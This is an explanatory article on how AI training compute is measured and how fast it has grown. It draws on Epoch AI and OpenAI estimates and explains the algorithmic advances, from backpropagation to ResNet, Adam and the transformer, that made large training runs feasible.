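# How the growth of AI training compute depends on algorithmic breakthroughs

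## What is training compute, and how fast has it grown?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. Both figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development.

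This growth required more money and chips, but those alone would not have been enough. A larger run is possible only if the training method can use many chips efficiently on one model, and it is worth the money only if it produces a better model. Both conditions have depended on algorithmic advances, meaning changes to a model's architecture, the optimiser that updates its parameters, or the training procedure. It is unclear how much of the growth depended on these advances and whether it can continue without similarly important new ones.

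### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Language models take in text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model's only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

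The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that was certain of the right token every time would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Gradient descent lowers the loss. After each batch of text, the computer calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. Later stages of training change the task. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model writes answers to problems and receives a reward for good ones.

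Training compute is the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, regardless of how fast the machines are. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, more than twenty times in a month. In principle, its owner could instead have used that month for a single run about twenty times the size of GPT-4's.

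### Six FLOP per parameter per token

The parameter count *N* and the number of training tokens *D* are enough for a good estimate of a language model's training compute *C*.

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Gradient descent then needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs, the latter so that the calculation can continue to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four FLOP per parameter.

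The rule, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) helped to make standard, leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, compares each token with the ones before it. In the forward pass, attention adds 2 × layers × window × width FLOP per token, where the window is the number of tokens the model reads at once and the width is how many numbers represent each token. For a standard transformer, the ratio of this addition to the compute the rule counts is window ÷ (12 × width). GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention added about 1.4 per cent. With the same width and a window of a million tokens, attention would take nearly seven times as much compute as everything else. Attention also takes a larger share of compute in small models because their width is small, as *From Bytes to Ideas*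 (2025) points out. The rule is still a good approximation for ordinary pretraining. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, cites multipliers between 5 and 8 and settles on 6.

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports 3.14 × 10²³ because the more exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's total. Llama has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 52 times as many tokens, so most of the increase came from more training data.

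For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, *N* counts only the parameters in use. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to write a text before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for writing each token and the usual 6 for learning from it, which makes the multiplier 8. If a reference copy of the model also scores the text for comparison, that adds another 2, making it 10.

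When a developer keeps *N* or *D* secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the seconds they ran and the share of peak speed they reached in practice. That share is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, according to Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. The two methods often agree well. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimates AlexNet's training compute both ways. Two graphics chips running for five and a half days at a third of their rated speed come to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a direct count of the operations comes to 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

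### The growth record since 1952

The same analysis produced the first well-known estimate of how fast training compute was growing. OpenAI picked fifteen systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the company DeepMind that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

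Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled data on 123 milestone systems and found slower growth. In their account, training compute kept pace with Moore's law until about 2010, then began to double every six months as deep learning took hold. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, and compute within that group doubled about every ten months. This third era is the weakest part of the paper. Sevilla and colleagues chose its 16 models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that fitted the choice, and they admit to little confidence in separating these models from the rest.

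Part of the disagreement with OpenAI is over how much compute AlphaGo Zero used. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI's newer table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The gap probably comes from whether one counts the simulated games that supplied training data, which took much more computation than adjusting the network. The choice of figure also affects how fast compute appears to have grown afterwards. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much.

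OpenAI's other large estimates are also uncertain. The one for Google's translation system includes a factor of about 32 to allow for a bigger dataset, and the one for Neural Architecture Search, a Google method for designing networks automatically, adds up the compute for 12,800 separate networks. The estimate for Xception, a Google image classifier from October 2016, is more straightforward. Training compute doubled about every five months from AlexNet to Xception, which is close to what later studies found.

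Epoch AI took over the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues had begun and tripled the number of compute estimates. It also replaced intuition with a fixed rule that defines a *frontier* model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. *Notable* models are a broader class that includes any model with more than 1,000 citations, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or wide use.

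| Source | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems with high compute | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 milestone systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 "large-scale" systems | Sept 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
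| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models (top ten) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–Sept 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 months |

Overall, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five per year. To check this, it projected fourfold annual growth forward from GPT-3. The projection puts the largest training run at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for those two models are close, at 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. However, the match somewhat overstates how well the growth rate predicts new models, because the data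 used to estimate the rate already included both. The data from before GPT-3 were consistent with growth by a factor of anywhere from three to seven per year.

The slowdown at the frontier around 2018 is harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments used far less hardware than was available, so once researchers saw that the methods improved with scale, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of it. Past about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth settled at a slower pace. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on small choices about which models to include. Returning the two AlphaGo programs to the data lowers estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

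### The largest runs as of late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It defines frontier models as the top five at any given time, and the trend among them has risen about 10,000-fold. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's overview of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

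The largest known training run may not be the largest that exists, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, each the largest known run of its time. If the largest runs had kept growing at that rate or at fivefold a year, they would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but this extrapolation is hard to check without published figures. A new model can also take less compute than the last. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose to focus on the stages after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending was still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending also covers experiments and running finished models,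 so it is a poor guide to the size of any single training run.

Published estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI's 90 per cent margin is a factor of 3 in either direction for its best-documented figures, 10 for less certain ones and 31 for speculative ones. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague. One Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵.

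When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute comparable models needed to do as well. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An algorithmic advance can also look like extra compute, because a better training method raises scores without raising compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason. It also advises researchers to leave score-based estimates out of any study that relates compute to performance.

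The growth rate is more reliable than the individual figures. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error in one estimate equals about eight months of growth, and the record since 2010 spans twelve orders of magnitude. Errors would distort the trend only if they were mostly in the same direction and grew over time. Growing secrecy makes that possible, but the estimates so far show no sign of a bias large enough to matter.

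### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Training compute is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, so the growth rates of these factors multiply. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Together the three rates give growth of 3.6-fold a year, below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI left out a fourth factor, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, which rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data. Epoch AI's *Compute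 scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, a source of growth that has a natural limit.

The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the measured fivefold growth, though the figures cover slightly different periods. On these numbers, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

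Neither calculation has a term for algorithms, but algorithms may still have contributed to the growth, because splitting a total into factors doesn't explain why each factor grew.

To use 1.69 times as many chips on a single model each year, developers need a way to divide one training run among them. According to OpenAI, they lacked a good one between 2014 and 2016. Large runs then used 10 to 100 graphics chips, and splitting the training examples across more chips helped so little that larger runs had limited value. In 2016 and 2017, much larger batches, automated search over network designs and learning from self-play let developers use more chips effectively in a single run for some applications. Specialised chips and faster connections between them also contributed. In the accounting, this growth appears as "more chips", although algorithms helped make it possible.

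Gains in chip speed also depend partly on algorithms. Epoch AI counts every FLOP equally, regardless of the number format's precision, and its *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement in the power efficiency of training compute to the move to shorter formats. Shorter formats increase rounding error, so this gain is usable only if the training procedure can tolerate that error.

Algorithms can also make a large run worth paying for. A company has little reason to multiply its training budget year after year if the models barely improve. Developers gained a reason once they had methods whose loss kept falling predictably as compute grew. Researchers describe this pattern with fitted formulas called scaling laws. If a company builds a cluster ten times the size because of a new method, the whole increase appears in the record as hardware.

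The other contribution is to get more performance from each FLOP. Suppose a new architecture needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what an old one did with 3 × 10²⁴. Researchers would call that a compute-equivalent gain of 3, but it would not appear in the record of training compute. A gain like this might lead a developer to spend less, since the old result now costs less, or to spend more, since each extra dollar now produces a better model. The runs behind a breakthrough can themselves use very little compute. The run behind the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a sixtieth of what Xception had used eight months earlier. The experiments for Adam, an optimiser published in 2014, took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI later used both in GPT-3, which took more than 40,000 times the compute of the original transformer.

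## Which advances made large, deep networks trainable?

A network with more layers can represent more complicated patterns, but it also takes more compute to train. For decades, adding layers past a certain depth wasted that compute, because training stalled or produced a worse model than a shallower network would have. Researchers removed the obstacles one at a time, mostly between 1986 and 2015, and the transformer later incorporated most of their fixes.

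### Backpropagation

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Early networks mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The obvious way to measure that change is to nudge the parameter, run the network again and compare the losses. This takes a forward pass for every parameter, so GPT-3 would have needed 175 billion forward passes for each training step. Its training would then have taken about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, tens of millions of times as much as Grok 4's.

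Backpropagation gets all the gradients from one forward pass and one backward pass. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). The forward pass stores the output *y* of every unit. The backward pass then starts at the top, where the effect of each output on the error is easy to calculate, and works down. For each unit it finds δ, the rate at which the error changes with the unit's summed input. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the parameter that connects unit *i* to unit *j* in the layer above, two rules are enough:

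gradient for *w*ᵢⱼ = δⱼ × *y*ᵢ

δᵢ = (slope of *i*'s activation function) × (sum over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × δⱼ)

Backpropagation saves computation by reusing results from the layers above. A parameter near the bottom affects the error by many routes through those layers, but the δ values one layer up already combine the effects of all these routes, so the calculation doesn't have to trace them again. This keeps the backward pass to the four FLOP per parameter per token in the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

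Backpropagation's efficiency doesn't depend on the details of neural networks, because it is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which finds the derivatives of any numerical program. Computing all the gradients takes at most a fixed multiple of the operations needed to compute the function itself, however many parameters there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) puts the maximum at six times the function's operation count, with two to three times being typical. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure.

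Baydin and colleagues also timed the alternatives on a formula from physics. Nudging took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula once when there were 8 variables, and 28.6 times as long when there were 50. The reverse method took 2.2 and 2.0 times as long, respectively, but it needs more memory because it must store the results of the forward pass for the backward pass.

Backpropagation was known before Rumelhart and his co-authors found it. Control theorists understood its main idea by the 1960s, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described it in a 1970 thesis, and Paul Werbos, David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed their own versions. *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay on these rival claims, credits Linnainmaa with "priority but no paternity" because his work had little to do with neural networks.

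The 1986 experiments were tiny. In one, a five-layer network trained on 100 of the 104 facts in a pair of family trees, such as who was whose aunt, and then answered the remaining four correctly. Rumelhart and colleagues worried that gradient descent might get stuck at a poor solution, but they saw this only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections gave gradient descent a way around the poor solutions. This was an early hint that larger networks could be easier to train, at least when the extra size didn't come from added layers.

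### Why the signal vanished

In the rule for δ, each step down the network multiplies the signal by the slope of an activation function and by a parameter. The sigmoid's slope, *y*(1 − *y*), is never more than 0.25. Along a single path through twenty sigmoid layers, with every parameter equal to 1, the signal therefore shrinks to at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², of its original size. The bottom layer would need roughly a trillion steps to move as far as the top layer moves in one.

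A real network has many such paths, and their contributions can add up or cancel, so the exact factor varies, but the exponential shrinkage is still hard to avoid. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) reviewed an analysis from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis that shows why simple remedies fail. Parameters below 4 in size can't make up for a slope of 0.25, while very large ones tend to push a unit onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it lengthens every step by the same factor and so leaves the ratio between the top and bottom layers unchanged.

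The signal can also grow too large. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, it grows about 3,300-fold over twenty layers, and the parameters swing wildly instead of settling.

Hochreiter analyzed recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and use the same parameters at every step. For backpropagation, a recurrent network that has read twenty words is equivalent to a network with twenty layers. Such a network could hardly learn that a word depended on one twenty places earlier, however long it trained.

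### The LSTM's additive memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's solution was to fix the troublesome factor at exactly 1. Their long short-term memory network, or LSTM, contains memory cells whose stored value changes only by addition:

new value = old value + (input gate × candidate input)

The cell carries its old value forward with a multiplier of 1.0 and no activation function. An error signal travelling back through the cell is therefore multiplied by 1 at each step, so it keeps the same size even after a thousand steps.

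In a cell this simple, the same parameter would have to let in relevant inputs and keep out irrelevant ones, so training would pull it in both directions. The input gate, a unit with an output between 0 and 1, solves this problem by learning from context when the cell should accept new information. An output gate similarly controls when the rest of the network can read the cell.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs could learn dependencies across more than 1,000 steps, though only on artificial tasks. They also found that many earlier tests of long memory were too easy, because choosing parameters at random solved them faster than the proposed training methods did. LSTMs led language modelling until the transformer, but they had to read text one step at a time, which limited how much of the work could be split across many chips.

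### ReLU and AlexNet

In image networks, switching to the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the activation function reduced the problem of small slopes. ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Along a path of twenty active units, the slopes multiply to 1 instead of 10⁻¹². Paths through inactive units carry no signal, but a wide network has plenty of others. ReLU also takes very little computation.

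Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used ReLUs throughout AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a preliminary test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25 per cent training error six times faster than the same network with tanh, a relative of the sigmoid. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older activation functions.

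AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters across the whole image. The network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. Krizhevsky and his co-authors split it between two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games, and training took five to six days.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. An entry counted as wrong on a photograph if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of several networks, but a single network's error rate was about 18 per cent, still far below the runner-up's.

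The contest compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the margin came from ReLU. AlexNet also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce memorisation, and its training set included shifted and mirrored copies of the images to make it larger. Depth mattered too, since removing any of the middle layers raised the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the main limits on the network's size were by then the graphics cards' memory and how long they were willing to spend on training. More compute would have let them train a larger network, which they expected to do better.

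### Initialisation and normalisation

ReLU solves the problem with the slopes, but the product also contains the parameters. These start as random numbers, and their typical size determines whether signals grow or shrink. Suppose every unit in a ReLU network receives 1,000 inputs. If the starting parameters have a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer shrinks the typical signal to 0.22 of its size, and twenty layers shrink it to about 10⁻¹³. With a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty layers enlarge it about ten million times. With a standard deviation of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045, the signal keeps its size. The general formula is √(2/*n*) for *n* inputs, where the 2 compensates for ReLU setting half of the units to zero. If the layers are equally wide, the same choice also preserves the size of the error signal as it travels back through the network.

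Careful initialisation requires no extra compute, but it only sets the starting point, and the balance can be lost as the parameters change. Normalisation restores it at every step. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the current batch of examples. Two learned parameters can then adjust the mean and spread. If a layer starts to halve its signals, normalisation doubles them again, and it also doubles the gradients in the backward pass. Transformers use variants that work on one token at a time, such as layer normalisation and the simpler RMSNorm.

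### ResNet and the limits of depth

He, Zhang and colleagues judged in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) that these remedies had largely solved the vanishing-gradient problem. Networks with tens of layers now started to learn, but the deeper ones ended up performing worse than the shallower ones.

Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research first tested plain networks, which stack one layer on another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one. The deeper network did worse even on the images it had trained on, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and then fails on new ones. The deeper network also had enough capacity, because it could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the rest pass their input along unchanged.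 Gradient descent did not find that solution or anything as good.

Residual connections solved this problem by making each block pass its input along by default. A residual connection adds a block's input *x* to its layers' output *F*(*x*), so the block produces *x* + *F*(*x*). If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push *F* towards zero. The addition needs no new parameters and almost no compute, so networks with and without it can be compared fairly. Kaiming He's team made that comparison on ImageNet, scoring only each network's first guess.

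| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Error, plain | Error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 billion | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | not reported | 21.43% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the compute per image. This slightly increased the error of the plain network, and training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem. In the network with residual connections, the added layers cut the error by almost three percentage points. Error kept falling up to 152 layers, though the three deepest networks also used a more efficient kind of block, so their gains are not due to depth alone. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57 per cent when allowed five guesses per image.

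Adding layers helped only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to 6.43 per cent at 110, then rose to 7.93 per cent at 1,202. The 1,202-layer network had learned its training images almost perfectly, so "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes the rise to overfitting on a small dataset. If so, the network needed more data, and extra compute alone would not have helped.

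In 2015, Kaiming He's team doubted that residual connections helped by curing vanishing gradients. Their plain networks, which lacked these connections, used batch normalisation, and the gradients they measured had a healthy size at every depth. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly for some other reason, which they did not identify.

A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, gave an explanation that does involve the product. The slope of *x* + *F*(*x*) is 1 plus the slope of *F*, so the shortcuts carry the signal back undiminished however small the slope of *F* becomes. To test this, they halved the signal on every shortcut in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, so the route through the shortcuts should carry only 0.5⁵⁴ of the signal, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The network's error rose from 6.61 per cent to above 20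 per cent, which they counted as a failure. When they also halved the blocks' own outputs, the error was 12.35 per cent.

"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" also tested shortcuts with trainable parameters, which could in principle have learned to pass the signal through unchanged. Networks with these shortcuts had higher training error than networks with identity shortcuts. The experiments are good evidence that a deep residual network needs shortcuts that leave the signal unchanged, but they do not explain why plain networks, which have no shortcuts, trained poorly even when their gradients did not vanish.

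In a separate test on simplified networks, *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found that residual connections reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.5 in plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, because the 44-layer plain network trained only when its learning rate was cut to a tenth of that used for the others.

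Transformers put a residual connection around every attention and feed-forward block. GPT-3 has 192 of these blocks, two in each of its 96 layers, which is more than the deepest network in He's ImageNet experiments had.

### Adam's step sizes

The remedies so far keep the gradient at a usable size. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, changes how the optimiser uses the gradient. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a parameter whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than another's moves a thousand times less. A rate that suits one parameter may be far too high or too low for another.

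Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One, *m*, averages recent gradients, and the other, *v*, averages their squares. With the usual settings, *m* reflects roughly the last ten steps and *v* the last thousand. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, the update is

change in parameter = −learning rate × *m* ÷ (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradient stays at 1 and another's stays at 0.001, *m* and √*v* are equal for each of them, and both parameters move by the full learning rate. If a gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values in *m* cancel while their squares in *v* do not, so the steps become small. Adam thus takes long steps where the gradients agree and short ones where they are mostly noise.

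Adam partly makes up for layers that receive weak signals, but it can't do so for a gradient of 10⁻¹², because ε is usually 10⁻⁸, which is far larger. Adam also stores two extra numbers for every parameter.

Transformers seem to need a separately adjusted step size for each parameter more than image networks did. ResNet trained well using gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not adjust the step for each parameter. One proposed explanation is that a transformer's loss curves much more sharply for some groups of parameters than for others, so no single step size suits them all. Tuning may also explain part of the gap between the two methods on transformers, since recent work has nearly closed it with carefully chosen settings.

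### Saving compute and making more of it usable

An algorithmic advance can reproduce an existing result with less compute, or it can allow a larger training run to succeed when it would otherwise have failed, and many advances do both. Backpropagation reduces the compute needed to calculate a gradient by a factor that grows with the number of parameters, and without that reduction nobody would have attempted a network of GPT-3's size.

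The usual measure of an advance, compute-equivalent gain, captures how much compute the advance saves better than how much more compute it makes usable. In the ImageNet experiment by He et al., plain and residual networks were almost equally accurate at 18 layers, so a test at that depth would have shown little gain, apart from the residual network's faster progress early in training. At 34 layers, the plain network did not catch up even with three times as much training. If an old method can never match the new one, the gain has no finite value.

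Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from individual parts of the transformer's design and training. Switching from layer normalisation to RMSNorm saved about 9 per cent. The choice between learning-rate schedules, which raise the step size gradually at the start of training and lower it later, changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent. They note that both kinds of change also make training more stable and more likely to succeed. A small test run can easily miss that benefit. Researchers can restart a failed run on one machine, but a failure weeks into a run on thousands of chips can waste a large part of the budget.

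Gundlach and colleagues also found that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, improved usability more than it saved compute. Plain gradient descent with momentum needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW to train a small transformer to the same loss, and the difference did not grow with scale. But training with plain gradient descent was noticeably less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 examples. This seriously restricts large runs, which usually use more chips by giving each one a share of a bigger batch.

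## How did training come to run on thousands of chips at once?

Developers can add compute to a training run by using more chips, faster chips, more of each chip's peak speed or more time. Time can't grow much, because developers will rarely wait more than a few months for a model. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a single Nvidia V100, a leading AI chip of the late 2010s, would need about 288 years to train GPT-3. Finishing in three months would take more than 1,100 of these chips, even if dividing the work caused no slowdown. The calculation also has to be one that many chips can share, and for language models the first obstacle to sharing it was the architecture.

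### Processing a whole text at once

An LSTM, like any recurrent network, summarises what it has read in a set of numbers called its state. It calculates the state after each word from that word and the previous state. The full text is available during training, so in principle a computer could work on every position at once. A recurrent network can't do this, because each state requires the one before it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that backpropagation has the same problem. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps forward and 1,000 back, however many chips are available. Developers could process several texts side by side, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) noted that memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

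Their alternative was the transformer, which replaces the chain of states with attention. In each attention layer, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query is used to look for relevant tokens, the key determines which queries a token matches, and the value is the information it passes on. The computer multiplies a token's query by every key to get a score for each pair. It then divides the scores by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens together,

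Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*ₖ) *V*

where each row of *Q*, *K* and *V* belongs to one token. If a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their values get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, long vectors would tend to produce very large scores, for which the softmax has almost no slope and passes back almost no gradient. Each layer runs several of these calculations side by side, called heads, with different matrices. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer also adds a vector to each token that encodes its position.

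Within a layer, no token's output depends on another's, so a chip can calculate them all together as a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still have to run in order, but the number of consecutive steps no longer grows with the length of the text.

A mask keeps a language model from seeing the token it must predict. It sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. One pass over 2,048 tokens then trains the model on 2,048 predictions, each based only on the text up to that point. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) gives the equations for both versions and notes that the masked calculation is equivalent to going through the text step by step. The advantage applies only to text that already exists, because a transformer that is writing new text has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

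Vaswani and his co-authors compared how the work in one layer grows with the number of tokens *n*, the width *d* and, for convolutional layers, the filter size *k*.

| Layer type | Operations | Consecutive steps | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² × *d* | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | *n* × *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *k* × *n* × *d*² | constant | logₖ *n* |

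These growth rates leave out constant factors. By these rates, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens and a width of 512. It takes more operations than a recurrent layer once the number of tokens exceeds the width. The short path between tokens also helps with vanishing gradients, since a signal no longer has to pass through every token in between.

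Convolutional networks could already process all positions in parallel, so parallelism alone doesn't explain the transformer's success. The transformer also translated better for the compute it used. On English-to-German translation, the large transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google's LSTM-based system scored 24.6 with about the same compute, and the best single convolutional model scored 25.2 with 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A smaller transformer beat both with 27.3 after 12 hours and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

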